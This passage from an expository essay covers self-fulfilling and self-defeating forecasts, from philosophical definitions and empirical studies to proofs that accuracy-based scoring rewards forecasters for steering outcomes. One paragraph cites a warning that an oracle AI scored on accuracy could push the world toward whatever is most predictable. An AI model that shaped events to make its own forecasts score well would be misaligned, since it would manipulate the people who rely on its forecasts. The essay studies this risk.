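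Kopec first corrects the definition by requiring that publication be enough to make a false prediction true or a true one false, then shows that this is too strict. In one example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each decide by coin toss. Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who hadn't planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Jones's chance is above 99.9 percent. The broadcast almost certainly changed the winner, but the prediction fails the stricter test because there is a tiny chance that it didn't. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event at all.

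Harel thinks definitions like Romanos's are too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles a field's open journals will publish, and the forecast comes true only because the article containing it adds one to the total. Publication makes the prediction true, although nobody believes it or reacts to it. Harel's definition therefore requires that people act on their belief in what the prediction states. The reaction function f gives another way to exclude this case. The article adds one to the total whatever number it predicts, so f is constant, and a different forecast in the same journal would have been wrong.

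Harel also wants to avoid claims about what would have happened otherwise, since scientists can't observe it. Harel proposes instead to compare whether a theory's predictions were false before people believed them and true afterwards, or the reverse. Researchers can check this, but other things may have changed between the two periods. Harel's definition also requires that the belief explain the reaction and that the reaction be sufficient for the result, and both are hard to establish without asking what would have happened otherwise.

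Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a published forecast with different alternatives. One is silence. If a numerical forecast is exactly right after publication, silence would have led to a different probability if and only if the forecast would have been false if kept private, which is close to Merton's requirement. The other is a different announcement, which is closer to Biggs's requirement. A still stricter proposal would require at least two fixed points, so that some other forecast would also have come true.

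The table applies these tests to four correct forecasts. The poll is the earlier bandwagon example, with voters who would have expected a tie without the poll.

| Forecast | Would silence have changed the chance or result? | Would a different forecast have changed it? | Are there several fixed points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comet's return | No | No | No |
| 0.9, printed about a calm bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
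| 0.1, printed about a calm bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| 56.25 percent, in a bandwagon poll | Yes | Yes | No |

Publishing a forecast of 0.1 for a calm bank changes nothing, because depositors already expect it. Comparing the outcome with what would happen without a forecast therefore misses that their shared expectation keeps the bank calm. Requiring two fixed points accounts for the bank but excludes the poll, even though the candidate would have had only 55 percent without it. That requirement is also too sensitive to tiny differences. With bad news of 0.055, the bank has only one fixed point, yet a fully believed forecast of 0.3 would still be within about a tenth of a percentage point of the truth.

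The best general test is whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome, since this test gives sensible answers in all four cases. Counting fixed points is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether the forecaster had a choice between correct answers.

### What a fulfilled forecast proves

Scientists often test a hypothesis by checking whether its predictions come true. Kopec measures how much a result supports a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If publishing a prediction guarantees that it comes true, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1, so the prediction's success is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

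When publishing a prediction only changes the probability that it comes true, its success can indicate almost anything about the hypothesis behind it. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. The table shows what a win for X indicates about the hypothesis, depending on how the voters react to the prediction.

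| Effect of the announcement | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A votes first, and if A chooses Y, B and C vote for X | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A votes first, and if A chooses X, B and C do too | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the third case, a correct prediction is evidence against the hypothesis that produced it. Kopec acknowledges that these reactions are artificial, but they show that there is no standard discount for a prediction known to be reflexive, because the correction depends on how people reacted.

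Kopec left probability forecasts to later work, but the bank example shows that they have the same problem. Suppose an economist's theory implies that a thousand banks are close to ruin. A newspaper publishes a 0.9 chance of a run at each, and about 900 have runs. One explanation is that the theory is right and depositors ignored the newspaper, so f is constant at 0.9. Another is that the banks were sound and depositors reacted to the forecast according to the example curve. Both explanations give each bank a 0.9 chance of a run after that announcement, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many banks there are. If the banks were sound, a rival economist whose theory implied a forecast of 0.1 could have had an equally good record if the newspaper had published that forecast first.

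The 900 runs still rule out some possibilities, since they would be extremely unlikely if the banks were sound and depositors had ignored the newspaper. A theory that implied a forecast of 0.3 would also have failed at the sound banks. The forecast's success is therefore good evidence that the published number is close to a fixed point, but weak evidence for the theory the economist used to choose it.

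The errors behind a self-fulfilling forecast are hard to correct in practice. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that such forecasts produce no error signal, so neither people nor machines notice the mistakes. Their examples include software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols there, and the patrols record more crime, whether or not more crime takes place. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, describe a defendant whom a risk-assessment tool classifies as likely to reoffend. A court imprisons the defendant, and prison is the main cause of the later crimes, so the classification is correct for the wrong reason.

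If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because the prognosis is poor, the patient's death appears to confirm the prognosis. Mertens, King and colleagues point out that false positives pass quality checks in such cases because the outcome always seems to confirm the prediction. More data of the same kind won't help, since every new case has the same flaw.

To tell the explanations apart, we need outcomes that followed different forecasts. Suppose the newspaper had printed 0.1 for a random half of the thousand banks. About 90 percent of that half would still have had runs if the banks were ruined, but only about 10 percent if they were sound. Merton made a similar comparison using history. White trade unionists in the United States had excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with few ways to get a job other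 than strikebreaking. Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is good evidence against the unionists' explanation, although those industries may have differed in other ways too.

Biggs describes how economic historians test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict its failure. If these factors don't, a self-fulfilling panic becomes more plausible. But historians may lack the figures that would have shown the bank was weak, so this method can make panics look more common than they were.

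## How strongly do real forecasts change what they predict?

If the reaction function f is nearly flat, publishing a forecast barely moves the outcome and nobody needs to search for a fixed point. To find out how steep f is, researchers need outcomes that followed two different announcements, p and q, in otherwise similar circumstances. The average slope between them is

(f(q) − f(p)) / (q − p).

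The average slope of f between two fixed points p and q is exactly 1, because f(p) = p and f(q) = q. An event can therefore have several correct forecasts only if, over some range, the outcome changes as much as the forecast does. Most effects that researchers have measured are much smaller, although few of these researchers set out to measure a slope.

### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

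In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people choose differently when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants.

The task adapts Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1, and Box B contained $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They read that an AI had predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. They didn't see the prediction before choosing, and they knew the contents were already settled.

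| AI's prediction | Participant takes only B | Participant takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | $3 | $4 |
| Both | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes earns a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. But people may treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they think the AI is right with probability a, they expect 3a dollars from taking only B and 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars from taking both, so they prefer B alone when a is above two thirds.

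In Study 1, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had filled it, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had. The difference was larger in Study 2, which had 601 people, where about 15 percent took only Box B with a random generator and 45 percent did with an AI. Another group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. This made no significant difference, with 42 percent taking only Box B.

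Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people did it. In Study 1, the odds roughly doubled, from 26/74 to 41/59.

The reason people gave up the dollar is less clear. In Study 2, participants on average expected the AI to be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, below the two thirds that would justify taking only Box B. Those who took only Box B also rated the AI about as accurate as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in how closely they tie their final choice to the one they expected to make, and hence to the prediction. Some participants' explanations suggest that they were confused. One took only Box B because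 they expected the AI to predict the safe choice, but under the rules that prediction would have left Box B empty. Although everyone had passed a comprehension check, mistakes like this could account for part of the effect.

The estimated cost was between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of earnings. The range is wide because a lost dollar is a smaller share of earnings for someone who could have had $4 than for someone who could have had $1. Both figures compare participants with people who always take both boxes, so they include losses that would also have occurred with a random wheel.

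Study 3 gave 303 people hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attend a second company's interview when the first company had already predicted their choice. The share who chose the equivalent of taking only Box B was 10.6 percent with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's, so the effect is not limited to AI.

Study 4 is the closest to a feedback loop. Each of 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted "only B" for about half of them and "both" for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last. The rise came from the "both" group, where the share taking only B fell to 30.6 percent. In the other group, that share stayed roughly level.

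Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the description fits, but the AI's authority may have contributed little to it. A prediction of "both" empties Box B, so people who took only B earned nothing round after round. They would presumably have learned to avoid an empty box without any AI. Study 4 had no repeated random condition that could separate this learning from the effect of the AI's authority, and none of the studies used a real predictor.

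The last round also allows a rough estimate of the average slope of f. Let p be the predicted share of people taking only B, so the two policies correspond to p = 1 and p = 0. The reported figures imply that f(1) was about 0.49 and f(0) about 0.31, so the average slope was about 0.18. A straight line between those points would have one fixed point, near 0.38.

### Students with a high-risk label

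From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label is meant to prompt the school to help the student, which should make the prediction less likely to come true.

The label changes at a cut-off, so two nearly identical students can receive different labels. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared 1,888 students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels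 may have had no effect.

Farina and Perdomo later cited this work as showing that graduation rates jump at the cut-off, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Perdomo and colleagues kept their original caution in the 2025 conference version. Even if the 4.8-point estimate is exactly right and f drops by that much, a forecaster who chose the best number near the cut-off would be wrong by only about 2.4 points.

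This method, called regression discontinuity, gives credible results only for students close to the line. A student with a score of 0.4 always gets the high-risk label, so there is no similar student without the label for comparison. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department also kept no systematic record of what schools did in response to the scores. If the label has no effect, we can't tell whether schools gave help that didn't work or gave no help at all.

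The scores were too low. White students with a score of around 0.35, for instance, graduated about 80 percent of the time. Most of this 45-point gap probably comes from a badly calibrated model rather than from the warnings, since it is more than nine times the estimated effect of the label.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of a whole warning system. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that the US Department of Education ran in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools assigned to use a warning system had slightly less chronic absenteeism than the others, but no detectable difference in suspensions or low grades. Many of the assigned schools had struggled to implement the system.

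### Medical forecasts that decide treatment

Doctors often judge a prediction model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

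Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this measure can improve while the model harms patients. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. This harms the patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy.

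Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with treatment 70 percent of the slow group and 50 percent of the fast group survive for six months. If the fast group loses treatment, its survival falls to 30 percent, so one in five of its patients dies as a result. The AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

A calibration check would reveal the change at first, since the model predicted 50 percent survival for a group in which 30 percent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any treatment that affected outcomes. But if the hospital refits the model to the new data, the model will predict 30 percent, the hospital will again withhold treatment, and 30 percent will survive. The refitted model is at a fixed point and looks well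 calibrated.

A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls.

These results come from proofs and simulations that assume two types of patient and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. In the simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not unusually strong. The results don't measure how often this happens in real hospitals. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model.

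Such a trial is unlikely for the decision to withdraw life support, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation at a single centre. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with full treatment was uncertain because they had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

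In 63.8 percent of cases at least one expert put that chance at 1 percent or more, but all the experts did so in only 15.9 percent. At least one expert put it at 10 percent or more in 14.2 percent of cases, and all of them did so in only 18 cases. So the experts thought that continued treatment would have changed little for most patients, but for a minority the forecast may have decided the outcome. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also learned to make such judgments from records in which withdrawn treatment and death tended to occur together.

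Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. Nobody withdrew their life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome and 68 had died or were severely disabled. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days had a good outcome. This suggests that for such patients a forecast of a poor outcome is right whether or not doctors act on it.

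However, there were at most 33 good outcomes, so a true false-positive rate of up to about 9 percent would be compatible with seeing no false positives. Doctors also knew the test results and could withdraw treatment after the fourth week. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patient recovered well. Had they withdrawn treatment without the delay, the forecast of a poor outcome would have come true only because they acted on it.

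Even where f is flat, meaning the forecast doesn't change the outcome, the records may not show it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones that change only how it comes about. An operative prophecy might lead doctors to stop treating a patient, who then dies because treatment stopped but would have died anyway. Nobody can check what would have happened if treatment had continued.

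### Voters, protesters and firms

The effects of election polls are hard to measure because close races attract both more polls and more voters. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* by studying a French voting reform. Some overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the winner, until the reform moved their vote earlier. The researchers estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. This effect is large, but it comes from learning a nearly certain result. Moving a pre-election poll from 52 to 54 percent could have a very different effect.

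A clear case of a self-defeating forecast comes from Hong Kong. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students whether they planned to join an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, they told a random subset how many students were actually planning to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to go.

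Economic expectations seem to push in the other direction, at least for prices. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used a survey that regularly told a random group of Italian firms the latest inflation rate. This changed the firms' forecasts, and firms that expected more inflation raised their prices more. They also cut employment and investment, so a forecast of inflation could reduce demand and partly undo its own effect on prices.

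### From one effect to a whole curve

The experiments in Hong Kong and Italy randomised individuals, which is a good way to learn how one person or firm responds. But f also includes everyone's response to everyone else. If a newspaper showed its forecast to a random tenth of a bank's depositors, a researcher could measure how many more of them withdrew, but not how the other nine tenths would react to the resulting queue. Measuring f requires randomising whole banks, elections or economies, and there are seldom enough of them.

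Two announcements would not be enough to find the fixed points anyway. Suppose researchers persuaded newspapers to announce a run probability of 0 for many banks like the one in the running example and 1 for many others. They would find runs at 8.1 percent of the first group and 94.6 percent of the second. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.865 and crosses the diagonal only at 0.6. The researchers would conclude that 0.6 is the only fixed point and that it is stable, but the actual curve has three fixed points, and 0.6 is the unstable one.

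Adding more announcements quickly increases the number of banks needed. An announcement of 0.8 leads to runs at 82.1 percent of these banks. Distinguishing that rate from 80 percent, with a margin of two standard errors, would require about 1,300 banks that all received the same forecast. The curve may also move during the measurement, since people trust a forecaster less after a string of errors.

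Online markets are one of the few places where researchers can randomise whole populations. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They assigned some people to one of eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but they ended with different hits. One song finished first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so quality limited the range of outcomes but did not fully determine them.

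In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then inverted a real popularity ranking of songs, showed it to new visitors as if it were true, and let downloads accumulate from there. Most songs moved towards their false popularity, but the very best ones eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking did not fully fulfil itself. The two experiments are some of the best evidence that one starting situation can lead to several lasting outcomes. They don't establish that any of the final rankings was an exact fixed point, since the rankings might have kept changing with more visitors.

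In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid the measurement problem by choosing f themselves. In *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback* (2009), Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues paid small groups to forecast a price that a computer then calculated from their average forecast. The only fixed point was 60, and the slope of f was about −0.95 in some markets and about +0.95 in others. Prices soon settled close to 60 in the markets with the negative slope. When the slope was positive, they often wandered away from 60 for many rounds, while the participants' forecasts stayed close to one another.

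With the positive slope, the participants were slow to correct themselves because their errors were small. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5, so each forecast misses by just 0.5 even though it is 10 away from the only fixed point. In a real market, where nobody knows f, a forecaster with that record could easily believe that 70 was right.

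## Does rewarding accuracy lead a forecaster to a self-consistent answer?

If a forecast can't affect the event, a proper scoring rule rewards only honesty. A forecaster who can affect the event can also raise their score by pushing the event towards an outcome that is easier to predict. To get the best score, they usually have to do some of this, which means announcing a number they know will be slightly wrong.

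Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a report p when the event has probability q. An announcement is performatively optimal if it maximises

S(p, f(p)),

where a change in p changes both the report and the probability it is compared with. The test for performative stability, by contrast, holds q fixed, and under a strictly proper score only fixed points pass it.

### Announcing 65 percent

Suppose the reaction function is

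f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6),

so that raising the forecast by four points raises the true chance by one. The only fixed point is 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty. Its expected value is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The first term in the brackets is the forecaster's error, and the second is the event's own uncertainty. Let the announcement be 0.6 + d, so that q = 0.6 + 0.25d. Then

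(p − q)² = 0.5625d²,

q(1 − q) = 0.24 − 0.05d − 0.0625d²,

and the expected score is 0.52 + 0.1d − d². This is highest at d = 0.05, an announcement of 0.65.

| Announced p | True chance f(p) | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.5200 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.5225 |
| 0.70 | 0.6250 | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | 0.5200 |
| 0.80 | 0.6500 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.5000 |

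An event with a 61.25 percent chance is a little easier to predict than one with a 60 percent chance, because it is further from a coin toss. By announcing 0.65, the forecaster accepts an error of 3.75 points in exchange for that small gain in predictability. Some exaggeration improves the expected score because the penalty for an error grows with its square, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to the exaggeration. The gain is therefore larger than the penalty whenever the exaggeration is small enough.

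The reward for this is tiny. A forecaster who tried both policies would need about 80,000 events under each before the difference in average score reached two standard errors. Nobody would learn to say 0.65 from a few years of experience, but a forecaster who knows f can calculate it.

If the reaction is self-defeating, the forecaster shifts the report in the opposite direction. With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25(p − 0.6), the best report is about 0.583, which raises the true chance to about 0.604. In both cases the forecaster moves the event's true chance away from 50 percent.

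### Why honest reports almost never win

Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives a simple rule for the best report under the quadratic score, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = s·(p − 1/2),

where s is the slope of f at p. In the example the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which matches the error in the table. At a fixed point the left-hand side is zero, so a fixed point can satisfy the rule only if it is exactly 1/2 or if the reaction happens to be flat there.

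Both of these are coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes and any smooth, strictly proper score. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is performatively optimal.

The result doesn't cover fixed points at 0 or 1. If announcing that a run is certain makes it certain, the forecast earns a perfect score, which no other report can beat.

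Weak feedback doesn't guarantee that the self-consistent forecast scores best either. For every strictly proper score and every interior fixed point, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a contraction that has this point as its only fixed point but gives some other report a better score. They start from f(p) = p, where every forecast comes true and an extreme one can score higher than the chosen point. They then move the values of f very slightly towards that point. This leaves the chosen point as the only forecast that is exactly right, but the extreme forecast is so nearly right that it still scores higher.

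### How large the error can be

If the slope of f is at most L in absolute value, the rule above limits the error under the quadratic score to L/2. When L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only fixed point. For L = 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and about 16.7 percentage points.

Some reactions reach both limits. If the slope stays at 0.25 but the fixed point moves to 5/6 (about 83 percent), the best-scoring announcement is 100 percent, after which the event happens 87.5 percent of the time. In simulations with straight-line reactions and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reached the limits for every slope up to 1/2.

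The logarithmic score, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, keeps forecasters closer to the truth. Its worst error is about 0.22L, less than half the limit for the quadratic score. It also never rewards a claim of certainty about an uncertain event, since the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. But it doesn't remove the incentive. In the original example, it moves the best report only from 0.65 to about 0.646.

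In the bank example, the incentive is much worse. The fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes its true chance 0.946 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, the lowest that any announcement can achieve. A newspaper that paid its forecaster by the Brier score would therefore reward announcing a certain run, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been self-consistent and made a run unlikely.

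Hudson finds the same problem in the intensive-care unit that gives extra care above a predicted risk of 70 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, at which the unit withholds the extra care and 90 percent of the patients die. A forecast slightly above 70 percent would trigger the care and save most of them, but it would be wrong by about 50 points instead of 20.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the errors in less contrived cases by generating 1,000 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes each. They abandoned 52 because the computation took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best-scoring report differed from the probabilities it produced by 0.100 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. A report that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another is off by about that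 much. The distance was below 0.042 in a quarter of the cases and above 0.138 in another quarter. The error depended more on how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probabilities than on how strong the reaction was.

Random reactions are not a sample of real ones, so the average of 0.100 is only a rough guide. The evidence in the previous section suggests smaller errors. If the reaction is a straight line, Naito and Shirado's repeated game implies a slope of about 0.18 and a fixed point near 38 percent. A forecaster would then get the best expected quadratic score by reporting about 34 percent, and about 37 percent of people would go on to take only Box B.

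### Designing a better score

For two outcomes, it is possible to choose a score that keeps the best report as close to the truth as desired. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex curve G(q), the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q. The rule for the best report becomes

p − f(p) = s·G′(p)/G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ is how fast that slope changes. For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 1/2, as before. If instead G(q) = exp(Kq), the ratio is 1/K at every p, so a large K makes the error small everywhere. With a slope of at most 0.25, K = 25 limits the error to one percentage point. In the original example, the best report falls from 0.65 to about 0.613, and the true chance is then about 0.603.

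This accuracy requires very uneven stakes. The penalty for a small error at p is proportional to G″(p), so with K = 25 the same error is penalized about 270,000 times as heavily near 75 percent as near 25 percent. An employer can't pay a human forecaster on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model trained on it might also predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They prove that for any score and a given strength of reaction, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities well away from 0 and 1.

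With three outcomes, even uneven stakes are not enough. The possible forecasts then fill a triangle, and contour lines on it connect forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were correct. For any proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues build a reaction in which moving the announcement along a contour moves the true probabilities towards a better score. Every such rule therefore has some reaction under which the highest-scoring report is wrong by at least a fixed multiple of L. The multiple in their proof is only about 0.013 when L is small, so the theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule for three outcomes but doesn't show that the unavoidable error is large.

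### The pull towards extreme answers

Even if a score kept the forecaster at fixed points, it would still give some of them higher expected scores than others. In the bank example, the fixed point 0.6 is an average of the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9, with weights 3/8 and 5/8. If a forecaster faced events with those two probabilities in those proportions, reporting 0.6 for all of them would get the same average score as an honest 0.6 on events with a 60 percent chance. Honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 would score higher on average, because the score is strictly proper. So at least one of the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 must have a higher expected score than 0.6.

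The argument applies under any strictly proper score to any fixed point that is an average of others. With two outcomes, the fixed point with the highest expected score is therefore always the highest or lowest probability. The quadratic and logarithmic scores give the same expected score at 0.1 and 0.9. The exponential score above gives a higher one at 0.9, so a forecaster who could bring about either result has a reason to prefer the bank run. A later section discusses other ways to choose between correct answers.

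Hudson warns that a forecaster with this incentive could push the world towards whatever is most predictable, whether or not anyone wants it. The concern applies especially to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Restricting a system to forecasts removes its other means of acting on the world, but it can still influence the world through the forecasts themselves.

### When the stable answer scores worst

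So far the best-scoring report has been fairly close to a fixed point in the examples with weak feedback. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the two can be as far apart as possible. In their example, a model has a single parameter θ, the outcome is z, and the loss is

(γ/2)θ² − βθz.

Take β = γ = 1, and suppose that using the model produces the outcome z = 0.75θ. For a fixed z, the best parameter is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model converges to 0. That is the only stable model. But if we count the model's own effect on z, the loss is

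0.5θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is higher at θ = 0 than anywhere else. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model has a loss of 0, while a model at either end has a loss of −25. Widening the range makes the gap as large as one likes.

An institution that retrained in the standard way would find that its model stopped changing and that the latest data gave no way to improve it, yet it would have the worst model available. In the example, this happens whenever the ratio ρ from the section on many quantities is between 1/2 and 1, a range in which retraining always converges.

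The same thing can happen to a probability forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event occur with probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.75(p − 0.5). Repeated substitution leads to the only fixed point, 0.5, where the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Every other announcement has a lower penalty. Announcing 1 makes the event happen 87.5 percent of the time and halves the penalty to 0.125, although the announcement is 12.5 percentage points too high.

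Finding the best-scoring model is easier when ρ is below 1/2. Miller and colleagues prove that the loss, including the model's own effect, is then convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get trapped at a poor model. The theorem assumes the usual smoothness and curvature of the loss and, roughly, that a compromise between two models never produces worse data than a mixture of the data from each. The example shows that the threshold of 1/2 can't be raised in general.

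Miller and colleagues compare stable models to people in an echo chamber, who hear only confirmation of what they already believe, and recommend optimising the loss directly. Oesterheld and colleagues instead want a forecaster that reports fixed points and doesn't optimise its own effect on the outcome. They disagree mostly about what the score is for. A company that loses money when its model makes mistakes may care about the total loss, including any it could have prevented by changing the outcome. A reader of a published forecast wants a number that is true and doesn't care how well the forecaster scores. A lender might care about both the total loss and whether its forecasts are true, and its borrowers might object to being made more predictable.

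Rewarding accuracy leads to a self-consistent forecast when the forecast changes the average outcome but not the uncertainty around it. Suppose the price in the commodity market is 12 − 0.5P plus a random shock with mean zero and fixed variance. The expected squared error of a forecast P is then (1.5P − 12)² plus the variance of the shock. The forecaster can't influence the variance, so the best forecast is the fixed point, 8. Miller and colleagues give a similar example about elections, in which the forecast shifts the expected margin but not the random variation around it. Probability forecasts are harder because changing the chance of a yes-or-no event also changes its uncertainty, unless the old and new chances add up to 1.

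### Beliefs that affect their own truth

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a parallel problem about belief. Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the fundamental aim of belief, and that the rules of rational belief are good ways to achieve it. Greaves asked what a person should believe on this view when their credence, or degree of belief, affects whether the belief is true. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, analyse three of Greaves's cases.

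In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers employees without much confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In Imps, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there.

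| Case | Credences that match the chances | Most accurate credences to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Any | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps | 1 for the visible child, 1/2 for each of the others | 0 for the visible child, 1 for each of the others |

In Leap, the reaction is f(p) = p, so every credence is a fixed point and the extreme ones score best. Promotion's only fixed point is exactly 1/2, which happens to be one of the cases where the honest report is optimal. In Imps, if Emily believes that the child she sees exists, her expected total Brier penalty is 2.5, all from her uncertainty about the other ten children. If she could make herself deny that the visible child exists, she would be completely wrong about that child but right about the rest, for a total penalty of 1.

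Most people think it would be irrational for Emily to accept this bribe. Greaves argued that under any plausible way of adding up accuracy, accepting the bribe would be the best choice in some case of this kind. She concluded that rational belief isn't simply a matter of pursuing accuracy.

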